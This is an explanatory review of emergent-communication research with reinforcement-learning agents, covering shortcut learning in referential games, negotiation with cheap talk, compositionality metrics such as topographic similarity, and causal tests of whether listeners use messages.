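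Agents trained with more distractors still used shortcuts. When Dessì and colleagues trained agents with 127 distractors and unaltered images, the agents chose the right photograph more than 90 per cent of the time, but they also succeeded on noise 43 or 85 per cent of the time, depending on whether they shared a vision network. Training on altered images reduced success on noise to chance, even with one distractor. The number of distractors thus affected how much information the symbols carried, while altering the images affected what that information was about. With both 127 distractors and altered images, some symbols had recognisable meanings, such as birds on branches or dogs indoors. The network's design also mattered. A sender built like Bouchacourt and Baroni's, trained with 127 distractors and unaltered images, scored at chance on noise, but it found the right photograph only 31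 per cent of the time.

In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, Mu and Goodman (2021) had agents communicate about categories instead of single objects. They argued that a game about one object seen by both agents encourages them to use accidental details, while people often talk about whole categories, as when a parent warns a child about all lions. In their concept game, the sender saw a set of examples, such as several red triangles, and the receiver had to pick out different red triangles from its own set of pictures. They scored how closely messages matched concepts, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 a perfect match. On images of shapes, the score was 0.04 for an ordinary referential game and 0.66 for the concept game. On photographs of birds, the scores were 0.05 and 0.26.

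The concept game was harder for the agents. With shapes, they classified 75 per cent of pictures correctly for concepts they had not seen in training, compared with 98 per cent in the referential game. Guessing would score 50 per cent in either game. Each round of the concept game still consisted of one message from a sender to a receiver, so the shortcuts came from what the usual games rewarded, and researchers could reduce them without adding turns.

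### Several turns and conflicting interests

Other researchers gave agents more to do. Baroni and colleagues mention a picture game with several turns and an experiment in which agents navigated realistic 3D environments. In Treasure Hunt, a game in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), one agent finds treasure and another collects it. At every time step, both agents act and send each other one of five symbols. Extra training incentives for sending informative messages and responding to them helped agents discover a useful code, but did not fully solve the problem. Researchers might prefer simpler games partly because agents are hard to train in games like these.

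*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) combined several turns with partly conflicting interests. Two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each knew how much it valued the items but not how much the other did. They alternated for up to 10 turns, and either could end the negotiation by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The number of turns varied at random, because with a fixed limit the first agent could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

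The agents could communicate through two channels. One showed them each other's proposals, which were binding. The other carried cheap talk, in the form of strings of symbols with no assigned meaning. These strings did not bind the sender, and the partner could not check them. Selfish agents received only their own reward, while "prosocial" agents received the sum of both agents' rewards.

Selfish agents obtained 75 per cent of the best possible joint reward when they could use only the symbols, no better than the 77 per cent they obtained without communication. They obtained 87 per cent when they could also see proposals. Prosocial agents obtained 99 per cent with symbols alone, compared with 95 per cent without communication. Cao and colleagues then trained a separate network to infer the agents' private values from their messages. For selfish agents it was right 21 and 25 per cent of the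 time, little better than the 20 per cent expected by chance, so their symbols carried almost no information about those values.

For prosocial agents, the network recovered the second agent's values 81 per cent of the time but the first agent's only 26 per cent. The second agent reported its values, and the first, which mostly repeated the same symbols, used them to work out the best division. Although these agents had several turns and equal roles, they settled into the one-way reporting of a referential game rather than dialogue, because a report from one side was enough to find a good division.

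Cao and colleagues took the results as support for the view that language needs cooperation to emerge. They read a 1982 analysis by the economists Crawford and Sobel as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. But Crawford and Sobel's model allows vague communication when the conflict is small. Cao and colleagues also suspected that communication failed partly because their agents had no memory of earlier games, and so could not punish a partner for lying.

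*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021) studied the cases between full cooperation and full conflict. It used a modified sender-receiver game in which each agent had a target on a circle and wanted the receiver to choose a point near it. The angle between the targets set the amount of conflict, from 0 degrees, where the agents wanted the same thing, to 180 degrees, where any gain for one was a loss for the other. Agents trained with ordinary learning methods communicated in partly competitive games, in proportion to their shared interest, but communication failed at about 120 degrees and above.

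Noukhovitch and colleagues also returned to the negotiation game, but could not reproduce Cao and colleagues' result for the symbol channel. When they changed the rule for ending a negotiation, selfish agents did learn to communicate, so the earlier failure may have had more to do with the game's rules than with self-interest. Their results agree with the economic theory that agents can communicate to some extent even when their interests partly conflict, and show how hard it is to draw a general conclusion from one complicated game.

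### The case for simple games

In a simple game, a researcher can change one condition and observe the effect. The circle game had only one message per round, but it showed the effect of conflicting interests more clearly than the negotiation game because only the angle changed. Dessì and colleagues' experiment with distractors has the same advantage. In a negotiation with hidden values, several channels and a random number of turns, a failure has many possible explanations.

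*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) makes a similar case for games in which agents exchange messages and then choose actions, with pay-offs set by a small table. Agents learn these games quickly, researchers can usually interpret what the agents do, and economists and evolutionary biologists already use variants to study signalling. Small simulations, such as Batali's and Kirby's, are also normal in research on language evolution. According to *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), experiments with people, neural networks and agents that follow the rules of probability all use sender-receiver games. Researchers can therefore compare how people and machines communicate in the same task, which would be much harder if every group built its own elaborate environment.

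Boldt and Mortensen argue that language may depend on interactions between many causes, so that removing one would change the effects of the others, though they agree that studying one aspect of language at a time makes the research more manageable. For example, later experiments support Kirby's finding about new learners and compositionality, but most deep-learning studies of compositionality used a fixed group of agents with no new learners. If learner turnover is the main cause of compositionality, such studies might overstate the effect of a smaller cause, such as network size.

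Simple games are still useful despite this objection. An experiment with a fixed pair can show that a condition is enough to produce some feature of a code in that setting, but not that the same condition produced the feature in human language.

### Which aims the criticism affects

The criticism matters most for the hope that learning from interaction would lead to general intelligence. Peters and colleagues still maintain that agents can gain a deeper understanding of the world by communicating to achieve goals. But an agent that sends one message and gets one reward has little interaction to learn from. If it can win with a single bit of low-level information, it also has little reason to learn concepts such as "dog".

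The shortcuts were a serious problem for researchers who wanted machines to talk with people, because a person cannot use a code based on obscure properties of an image. Altering the images and asking for concepts both reduced this problem. But Dessì and colleagues did not test whether their symbols were clear enough for people to work with, and sending one symbol at a time is still far from conversation.

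The criticism applies much less to the scientific study of language evolution, where researchers often simplify on purpose. For that work, the game has to include the causes under study. A referential game is a reasonable way to study how two agents come to share a convention, but it can't show why people ask questions. A scientist who uses one to study the origin of word meanings also has to show that the symbols have such meanings, because the noise experiment showed that this can't be assumed.

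For engineers who want a protocol for machines, a shortcut is a fault only when it breaks under ordinary conditions. Dessì and colleagues trained agents with separate vision networks on unaltered images. These agents identified the right photograph 91 per cent of the time, but only 2 per cent when the test images were randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred. Agents trained on altered images still got 66 per cent right. Two robots rarely see an object from the same position, so a code learned from unaltered images would be of little use to them. The criticism should not count against the many studies of communication in grid worlds that did not use single-turn games.

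## Measuring how human-like an invented language is

Winning a game shows that a code works, but several of the field's aims also required the code to resemble human language. Researchers therefore used human-likeness metrics, which score how far a code shares some property of human language, and focused mostly on compositionality. By 2020 there was evidence that agents whose codes scored high often lacked the abilities researchers hoped for.

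Lazaridou and Baroni explain that compositionality mattered so much because an agent with a word for "blue" and a word for "circle" can describe a blue circle even if it has never seen one. Many researchers assumed that agents would need a compositional code to generalise to new combinations like this.

### Topographic similarity

The commonest measure of compositionality is topographic similarity. Brighton and Kirby defined it in 2006 for simulations of language evolution, and Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues brought it to neural agents in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018). The idea is that in a compositional code, similar objects get similar messages. The measure compares every pair of objects with the corresponding pair of messages:

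$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}_{\,i<j}\Big(\operatorname{rank}\, d_X(x_i,x_j),\ \operatorname{rank}\, d_M(m_i,m_j)\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two objects, $m_i$ and $m_j$ are their messages, $d_X$ is the distance between objects, and $d_M$ is the distance between messages. Because the correlation uses ranks, only the order of the distances matters. The score is 1 if the two orders match perfectly, around 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if similar objects tend to get dissimilar messages.

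A simple distance between two objects is the number of attributes in which they differ. For messages, nearly all studies use the edit distance, which is the smallest number of symbols one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other.

Take four objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. One pair of agents calls them aa, ab, ba and bb, in that order. A second pair swaps the last two messages, so the blue circle is bb and the blue square is ba. The table shows the distances.

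| Pair of objects | Attributes that differ | Edit distance, first code | Edit distance, second code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first code, the message distances match the object distances exactly, so the score is 1. In the second, the two pairs of objects with nothing in common get messages that differ by only one symbol, and the score is −0.5. Both codes give each object its own message, so the agents win every game with either one.

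The second code also follows a rule, however. Its first symbol still gives the colour, and its second symbol repeats the first for a circle and differs from it for a square. Someone who had learned three of the messages could work out the fourth. Topographic similarity gives this rule a negative score because it only detects rules that give similar objects similar messages.

### Compositional languages with low scores

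Human languages often break the same assumption. "The sofa is cheap" and "that couch costs little" mean nearly the same thing but share few words, while adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning. Bailey and colleagues list synonyms, words with several meanings, free word order and negation as features that can lower the score of a compositional language.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, introduced two measures that look for more specific kinds of structure. Positional disentanglement is high if each position in a message carries information about only one attribute, as in "red triangle", where the first word gives the colour and the second the shape:

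$$\text{posdis}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{I(s_j;a^j_1)-I(s_j;a^j_2)}{H(s_j)}$$

Here $L$ is the message length, $s_j$ is the symbol in position $j$, and $H(s_j)$ is that symbol's entropy, a measure of how much it varies. $I(s_j;a)$ is the mutual information between the symbol and an attribute $a$, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. $a^j_1$ and $a^j_2$ are the two attributes about which the symbol is most informative. The second measure, bag-of-symbols disentanglement, ignores order and uses the number of times each symbol occurs in the message instead of the symbol in each position.

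The next table shows all three measures for five codes that describe the same four objects. In the last three codes, a means red, b blue, c circle and d square. One of these three also has e as a second word for red, and another reverses the word order in one message.

| Messages for red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square | Topographic similarity | Positional | Bag-of-symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
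| aa, ab, ba, bb | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| aa, ab, bb, ba | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| ac, ad, bc, bd | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ac, **e**d, bc, bd (synonym) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| ac, ad, bc, **db** (free order) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |

One synonym lowers the topographic similarity from 1 to 0.71, and one reversed message lowers it to 0.5, although every word keeps its meaning. The measures also disagree with each other. The first code gets the maximum score on two of them and zero on the third, because its symbols mean different things in different positions. The measures disagree outside toy examples too. Across the codes that Chaabouni and colleagues' agents developed, topographic similarity had a correlation of only 0.08 with the positional measure and 0.38 with the bag-of-symbols measure.

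### Compositional codes under tight limits

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) contains one of the earliest warnings about invented codes, made without any of these scores. The agents played a game of questions and answers. The answering agent saw one of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four styles and four shapes. The questioning agent could not see the object but had to report two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, and only the questioner knew which two. Each agent sent one symbol in each of two rounds, and then the questioner reported the two attributes. Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest.

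The agents learned to answer perfectly on the training objects in all three versions of the game. Their accuracy on new objects differed between versions, and guessing would get both attributes right about 6 per cent of the time.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
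| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols each, the agents hardly used the questions. The answerer gave each object its own pair of symbols, so the questioner could not interpret the messages for new objects. Kottur and colleagues had expected that three question symbols and 12 answer symbols, matching the three attributes and their 12 values, would be enough for a compositional code. Instead, the questioner conveyed the whole task with its first symbol, and the answerer identified the pair of values through the combination of its two replies, so the second reply had no meaning without the first.

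In the last version, the researchers cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and wiped its memory between rounds. The questioner then asked about one attribute at a time, and a reply such as 1 meant "blue" whenever the question was about colour. But with these limits the researchers had come close to designing the code themselves, because two replies from a vocabulary of four have 16 combinations, exactly the number of value pairs that the questioner had to distinguish.

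The experiment shows that these agents did not prefer a compositional code when other codes worked just as well. It gives weaker evidence about which limit mattered, because the last version changed both vocabulary and memory. The test was also small. It used a fifth of the 64 objects, or about 13, with six possible tasks for each, so the percentages are based on about 78 questions.

### Generalising without compositionality

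Three years later, Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether agents with more compositional codes were better at describing new combinations. They used a reconstruction game with two to four attributes and four to 100 values for each. They trained the agents on 90 per cent of the possible objects and tested them on the rest, so the agents might see blue triangles and red circles in training but blue circles only in the test.

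Test accuracy rose with the number of possible objects (correlation 0.86), and agents with enough variety in training generalised almost perfectly. This weakens the pessimistic reading of Kottur and colleagues' result, since 64 objects may have been too few for any ordinary network to find the pattern.

Compositionality made little difference to test accuracy. Chaabouni and colleagues compared codes within each of 141 combinations of game settings, and found a significant correlation between test accuracy and any of their three measures of compositionality in only four combinations. At their 1 per cent significance threshold, chance alone would produce about that many across three measures and 141 combinations. In one combination, agents with more than 98 per cent test accuracy had codes whose topographic similarity ranged from 0.11 to 0.64.

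The study could have missed moderate relationships within a setting, because most settings had at most 10 successful runs. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be significant at the 1 per cent level. The wide range of scores among successful codes is stronger evidence that agents can generalise without a high score.

A code with a low or middling score can also have structure. Chaabouni and colleagues analysed one code that used three-symbol messages to describe objects with two attributes. The receiver could identify the first attribute from the third symbol alone 89 per cent of the time, and the second attribute from the second symbol alone 68 per cent of the time. The first symbol settled the remaining ambiguous cases. The researchers compare this to the way people use context to tell which meaning of a word applies.

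Among codes that scored above 0.5 for positional disentanglement, 90 per cent had a test accuracy above 80 per cent, compared with only 11 per cent of those that scored above 0.5 for topographic similarity. Topographic similarity, the field's standard measure, was thus a poor guide to generalisation in both directions.

Chaabouni and colleagues did find a benefit of compositionality. They kept the trained senders fixed and trained new receivers to understand them. Receivers of the original type learned the more compositional codes faster, with a correlation of 0.87 between topographic similarity and learning speed. The correlation was 0.35 for receivers that used a different type of network. This fits earlier research on iterated learning, in which each generation learns its language from the previous one.

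Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) questioned even this benefit in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*. They wrote the messages themselves so they could control how compositional the code was. Depending on the task, agents learned a non-compositional code as quickly as a compositional one and generalised as well, or better. For example, if the receiver has to produce a scrambled version of an object, it can copy a message that is already scrambled in the same way, but it has to do the scrambling itself if the message is a compositional description of the original object. The benefit of a compositional code therefore depends on what the receiver has to do with the information.

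### Disputes about the 2020 result

Auersperger and Pecina (2022) objected in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* that the test had been too easy. When researchers pick test objects at random, the agents have already seen every value in many combinations. People can use a new word after hearing it once or twice, and Auersperger and Pecina argued that compositionality should help with this.

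Auersperger and Pecina repeated the game with two attributes of 100 values each, but included one special value in only three training examples. They tested the agents on all the other combinations with that value. Networks of the original type got none right, although they scored 91 per cent on ordinary new combinations. Networks with a modified attention mechanism, which selects the parts of the input to use at each step, scored 42 per cent on the special value and 98 per cent on ordinary new combinations. Every run that did well on the special value had a high score for topographic similarity or positional disentanglement, but some codes with high scores failed. Auersperger and Pecina concluded that compositionality is necessary for this kind of generalisation but does not guarantee it.

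However, every successful run used the modified networks, which the researchers had chosen because they did well on similar problems. The network may therefore have caused both the higher scores and the better generalisation. In a separate test with perfect, hand-written messages, receivers of the original type got only 44 per cent of the special combinations right, compared with 100 per cent for the modified ones. An agent that cannot interpret a compositional message correctly will not benefit from receiving one. Even so, Auersperger and Pecina showed that the 2020 conclusion depended on the choice of test. Testing on random objects measures whether agents can recombine familiar values, not whether they can use a value they have barely seen.

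Conklin and Smith made another objection in 2022, which also appears in *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). They argued that invented codes are often compositional but contain a lot of variation, such as synonyms, which the usual measures wrongly count as a lack of structure. They introduced four measures of variation and found that compositional structure reliably emerged once they took variation into account. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* accepts this and concludes that there was probably never a real mismatch between people and neural agents.

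The toy codes above show that the problem Conklin and Smith describe is real, but a measure that tolerates variation also needs a limit on how much it tolerates. If a code had a different word for "red" for every red object, these words could all be called synonyms, but they would be no more useful for describing a new red object than arbitrary names. Whether an apparent synonym has a general meaning depends on whether agents can use it for something new.

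Topographic similarity has a further problem with photographs, because nobody knows which attributes the agents are describing. At NeurIPS in 2022, Rita, Tallec and colleagues reported that when agents communicated about images, better generalisation was not associated with higher topographic similarity. The result was the same when they used labelled attributes to measure the distance between photographs of faces. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the agents may represent similarity between images differently from the measure used to calculate the score. This fits Bouchacourt and Baroni's finding that a sender could represent a cabin and a telephone as nearly identical.

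### Long messages for common meanings

Researchers also compared word length in invented languages with word length in human ones. In every human language studied, frequent words tend to be shorter than rare ones, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested whether neural agents would follow it.

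Their sender had to communicate 1,000 different inputs, with frequencies as uneven as those of words. The most common input came up 13 per cent of the time, 1,000 times as often as the rarest. Messages could have up to 30 symbols, and the sender decided when to stop. The table gives average lengths, weighted by frequency. The artificial codes use an alphabet of 40 symbols. Random typing means hitting keys at random until hitting the one that ends the message.

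| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
| Arabic | 3.14 |
| English | 3.68 |
| Agents with a penalty for long messages | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Agents without a penalty | 29.40 |

The agents used nearly the maximum length for every message, and gave the most frequent inputs the longest ones. To find out why, Chaabouni and colleagues examined networks before any training. Untrained senders did not favor long messages and produced symbols as if typing at random. But untrained receivers represented the long messages that trained agents used as further apart than shorter messages, which made the long ones easier to tell apart. Training did not penalize length, so nothing offset this advantage. When the researchers added a small penalty for each symbol, the agents began to give frequent inputs shorter messages, though fewer runs succeeded.

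The paper cites experiments in which people also preferred longer messages when these took no extra effort. The human pattern therefore seems to depend on longer messages taking more effort, which they did not in the original game. The study uses a human-likeness metric well, because the researchers measured real languages in the same way, found a difference, and then removed most of it by changing its suspected cause.

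### What the field chose to measure

Boldt and Mortensen counted the contributions of 245 papers. The largest group, 116 papers, showed a relationship between a variable in the environment and a variable in the language. They consider these contributions too unfocused to be goals for a line of research, though they don't dismiss them. The next largest group, 46 papers, was about compositionality. It was by far the most popular topic related to linguistics, but none of the papers they reviewed treated it from a strongly linguistic viewpoint. Boldt and Mortensen suggest that one reason may be that all human languages are compositional in broadly similar ways. Linguists therefore have little need for a score that measures whether a language is compositional at all.

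Boldt and Mortensen also found that many metrics appeared in only one paper, which made it harder to build on earlier results. If one group measures the effect of vocabulary size with one metric and another group measures the effect of memory with a different metric, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

Measures of compositionality were more standardised than this suggests. In Bailey and colleagues' table of how 35 studies assessed it, 26 used topographic similarity and 26 tested generalisation. Most researchers who used topographic similarity also calculated it in much the same way, and Bailey and colleagues knew of no systematic attempt to vary its distance measures. They suggest a distance measure that ignores word order. In the toy example, this would raise the score of the code with one reversed message from 0.5 back to 1. But it would also treat "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves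 John" as identical, so no single replacement would suit every language.

### Whether human language was the right target

Travis LaCroix, a philosopher of science, argued against the focus on compositionality as early as 2019, in *Biology and Compositionality*. Compositional signals are extremely rare among animals. The best evidence for them comes from a few species of African forest monkeys, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 25 million years ago. If that ancestor had a simple form of compositional syntax, almost all of its other descendants must have lost it, including the great apes. LaCroix considers this implausible and concludes that human syntax has no known precursor in nature. On this view, researchers who think language evolved gradually should not make compositionality their target. LaCroix proposes reflexivity instead, in which agents use the signals they already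 have to influence how they develop new ones.

This argument has a gap, because compositional language could have evolved gradually after the human line split from that of chimpanzees, in species that are now extinct. Its absence in living apes would then be weak evidence about whether it developed in small steps. The argument also applies only to researchers who want to explain the origin of language. But reflexivity was worth suggesting, because in most games agents develop one code for one task and never have to build on it.

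Galke and colleagues kept human language as the target but thought the agents lacked some of the causes that shaped it. In *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022), they named two, limited memory and alternating between speaking and listening. A speaker with limited memory can't store a separate message for every meaning, so regular patterns should help. Researchers can test this idea, and it fits Kottur and colleagues' result with the memoryless agent. But if Conklin and Smith are right about variation, some of the difference between people and machines that Galke and colleagues wanted to explain may have come from the metrics.

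Boldt and Mortensen argued that researchers should try to recreate human language as a whole. They said that nearly all uses of emergent communication depend on resemblance to human language, but that no paper had explicitly attempted to reproduce all of it. They wanted the field to begin by working with linguists to decide which properties matter most. They speculated that success would take networks with billions of parameters, populations of hundreds of agents, realistic limits on the agents' cognition and much richer environments. Their proposal would stop researchers from treating one property as a substitute for all the others, but it would also make experiments far more expensive and much harder to interpret. Boldt and Mortensen conceded that the full goal may be impossible.

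Bailey and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They want researchers to converge on topographic similarity and generalisation, so that results are comparable, and to develop versions of topographic similarity that can handle synonyms and free word order. They favour these two approaches mainly because they are the only ones researchers have managed to apply without knowing which concepts the objects contain. When the concepts are unknown, they suggest measuring the distance between objects in the agents' own representations. This would show whether messages reflect how the agents represent the objects, but not whether people could understand the messages. A code that gave cabins and telephones similar messages could get a high score if the agents represented the two similarly.

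### When a proxy misleads

Topographic similarity is a legitimate measure when the question is about structure itself, such as whether limited memory makes messages more regular. Chaabouni and colleagues also used it soundly in their experiment with new receivers, because they measured structure and learning speed separately and then checked whether the two were related.

The score becomes a problem when researchers use it in place of what they want to know. They can easily measure generalisation directly by testing agents on unseen objects, so they need not infer it from the code's structure. A higher score also may not mean a more human-like language. Bailey and colleagues cite work suggesting that topographic similarity underestimates the compositionality of natural languages. If so, a code that scores close to 1 may be more regular than any human language, and raising the score could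 make it less human-like. To find out, researchers would have to score human languages on comparable material, as the 2019 study of message length did.

Vithanage and colleagues, whose study is included in Bailey and colleagues' review, built an approximation of topographic similarity into the training objective. This may be useful for an engineer who wants a regular code, but a high topographic similarity score is then not evidence that communication alone would have produced that regularity. Agents could also satisfy the formula without gaining the flexibility that made compositionality attractive.

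A measure tied to a purpose avoids some of these problems. Boldt and Mortensen describe a 2022 measure by Yao and colleagues that judges an invented language by how well a machine can translate it into a human one. Yao and colleagues wanted to find invented languages that could serve as practice data for systems that process human language. Such a measure cannot explain why an invented language has the structure it has, but it is more closely related to that use than the correlation between two sets of distances is.

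## Testing whether messages change what the listener does

A code can score highly on topographic similarity, a measure of compositionality, even if the listener ignores it, because researchers calculate the score from only the objects and the speaker's messages. In a referential game, success shows that the listener uses the messages, since it cannot reliably find the target without them. But agents in a grid world or a negotiation can also earn reward through their other actions, so high reward doesn't show that their messages had any effect.

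Ryan Lowe and colleagues showed in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) that agents can appear to communicate while their partners ignore their messages. Jakob Foerster was a co-author, so the criticism came from within the field.

### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues separated two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it sees or does. Positive listening means that at least one message would make the other agent behave differently than an empty message would. Most agents that can communicate meet both definitions to a small degree, so researchers have to measure how strong each effect is.

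Most papers at the time reported that reward rose when the agents had a channel, and then showed which messages tended to accompany which situations. Such patterns are evidence of signalling but not of listening. One measure of signalling is speaker consistency, which Jaques and colleagues had introduced in 2018:

$$SC=\sum_{a}\sum_{m}p(a,m)\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

Here $p(a,m)$ is the share of games in which an agent sends message $m$ and then takes action $a$, $p(a)$ is the share in which it takes action $a$, and $p(m)$ is the share in which it sends message $m$. The sum is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, and is 0 if the two are unrelated. With two equally common actions, the maximum is 1 bit, or about 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units that Lowe and colleagues used.

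Inferring listening from a high score seems reasonable, because an agent has no obvious reason to announce its plans to a partner that ignores them.

### Messages that nobody used

Lowe and colleagues tested this inference with matrix games, in which a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of actions. In one classic example, two people choose between an opera and a fight. The first gets 2 and the second gets 1 if both go to the opera, these payoffs are reversed if both go to the fight, and neither gets anything if they split up. The agents could first exchange messages that did not affect the payoffs. A randomly chosen agent sent a symbol, the other replied, and then both acted at the same time.

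When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate, probably because adapting to each other's habits was easier. The researchers therefore drew new random payoffs for each round, which made a partner's next action harder to predict. Each agent had two, four or eight actions and a vocabulary of four, six or ten symbols. Each agent could see both agents' payoffs.

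The agents now seemed to communicate. With two actions, speaker consistency was about 0.2, compared with 0.001 for random messages, and plots of the agents' choices showed one agent clearly announcing its next action. The researchers then repeated the training with various parts of the system changed, and the table shows speaker consistency in each case.

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
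|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Agents receive random symbols instead of each other's messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output never trained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

In the second row, no messages reached the other agent, so they could not have helped it, but they still predicted the sender's actions just as well. The agents also earned about as much without them. In the two-action game, average reward was 1.42 with random symbols and 1.43 with real messages, and the differences were similarly small in the larger games.

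The network's design explains this result. Each agent processed its input through two shared layers, followed by one output layer for the action and another for the message. To choose actions well, the network had to represent situations that called for different actions differently enough in the last shared layer for a simple output layer to distinguish them. The message layer read from that same shared layer, so even with random, untrained weights it tended to produce different symbols for those situations.

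When the researchers gave messages and actions separate networks, most of the correlation went away. They wrote that it disappeared completely, but in the games with four actions it was still 0.12, well above the 0.008 for random messages. Shared layers account for most of the correlation in those games, but perhaps not all of it.

The agents did not use this accidental information. To find out why, Lowe and colleagues trained small additional networks to predict an agent's action, with and without its message as input. The predictions were about equally accurate. Both agents could see the payoffs, so each could already work out roughly what the other would do, and the message added little.

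The failure is especially likely in these games because neither agent has any hidden facts to report. Lowe and colleagues thought it could happen wherever actions and messages share layers, a usual design in reinforcement learning, though they did not claim it would be common. They found the same pattern when agents played repeatedly, remembered the last five rounds and learned by a different algorithm. Even one clear counterexample shows that a correlation between an agent's messages and its own actions doesn't prove communication.

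### Intervening on the message

The most direct way to find out whether an agent listens is to change the message and see whether its behaviour changes. Lowe and colleagues turned this into a score, the causal influence of communication. Jaques and colleagues developed a variant at the same time and used it as an extra reward in training. The calculation has five steps:

1. Generate a new game, and hold fixed everything the listener sees apart from the message.
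2. For each possible message $m$, look up the probability that the sender would send it. Then give the listener that message and record the probability of each action $a$.
3. Multiply the two probabilities to get $p(a,m)$, and add up the results over all messages to get $p(a)$.
4. Calculate the mutual information between the message and the listener's action in this one game.
5. Repeat for many games and take the average.

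For $T$ games, the formula is

$$CIC=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{a}\sum_{m}p_i(a,m)\log\frac{p_i(a,m)}{p_i(a)\,p_i(m)},\qquad p_i(a,m)=\pi_L(a\mid o_i,m)\,\pi_S(m\mid o_i)$$

where $o_i$ stands for what the agents see in game $i$, $\pi_S$ is the sender's policy and $\pi_L$ is the listener's. The formula resembles the one for speaker consistency, but it uses the other agent's action, and the experimenter chooses the messages instead of just recording them.

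By this formula, a listener that ignores every message scores 0. The published minimums are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available symbols. The published scores therefore appear to include a constant, and only the excess over the minimum is informative. The excess averaged 0.022 in games with two actions, 0.005 with four and less than 0.001 with eight. The score was within 2 per cent of the minimum in 89 per cent of games with two actions, 98 per cent with four and 99.9 per cent with eight. Messages therefore had a small effect in some of the smallest games and almost none in the others.

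It is important to calculate the score within each game, as an example from the paper shows. Suppose agent 1 has two actions and always announces truthfully which it will take, and agent 2 always chooses its best reply. Because the payoffs are random, the best reply to a given announcement differs from game to game. Here are two such games:

| Announcement by agent 1 | Agent 2's reply in game A | Agent 2's reply in game B |
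|---|---|---|
| "Action 1" | Action 1 | Action 2 |
| "Action 2" | Action 2 | Action 1 |

If someone pools records from many games like A and B, each of the four combinations of announcement and reply makes up a quarter of the cases. Each announcement and each reply also makes up half, so the mutual information is

$$4\times\tfrac14\log_2\frac{1/4}{1/2\times 1/2}=0\ \text{bits}$$

Agent 2 seems to ignore its partner. But within game A the announcement determines the reply completely. If both announcements are equally likely, the two combinations that occur each have probability one half, and the result is

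$$2\times\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/2\times 1/2}=1\ \text{bit}$$

An older measure called instantaneous coordination pools games in this way. Lowe and colleagues found no other existing metric designed to detect listening, and it would detect none in this agent. With random payoffs, agent 2's best reply depends on the announcement in half of all games. In the other half, one action is better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does, so the average within-game dependence is half a bit.

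The published algorithm can also miss the influence of messages, because it weights each message by the probability that the sender would send it. If the sender is certain what to say in every game, one message gets all the weight and the score is 0, no matter how much the listener's actions depend on the message. Giving every message equal weight avoids this, but the listener may react oddly to messages it would never normally receive in that situation.

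Simpler tests also have problems. Researchers could switch off the channel after training and see whether reward falls, but neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so reward might fall even if the agent had learned nothing from the messages. Lowe and colleagues preferred to train agents from scratch with and without a channel, and regarded a gain in reward as strong evidence of communication. Lazaridou and Baroni were more cautious, because a channel adds capacity to the network, which might help the agents learn even if they don't use it to communicate. The weight a listener's network gives to its message input isn't enough evidence either. In the matrix games, the message weights were about as large as those on the payoffs, although the messages had almost no effect.

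Agents can also communicate through a channel the experimenter isn't examining. Lazaridou and Baroni mention negotiation and tool-choice games in which agents passed on information by how many turns they took before ending the game, whatever the messages contained.

A high causal influence score shows only that the listener reacts to the message. The agents that could play the photograph game with random noise would have passed a causal influence test easily, because the receiver relied on the message to choose. The tests of noise and new concepts are better at showing whether the message meant anything a person would recognise.

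### How widely researchers adopted causal tests

Later researchers took up the distinction between signalling and listening, but few tested for listening. Peters and colleagues list 19 of their 181 papers under positive listening, compared with 54 under compositionality. The 19 include Lowe and colleagues' own paper, three reviews and a robot study from 2008, so at most 14 are experiments that took up the idea. Peters and colleagues also say that measures of how agents use language are less common than topographic similarity and tests of generalisation.

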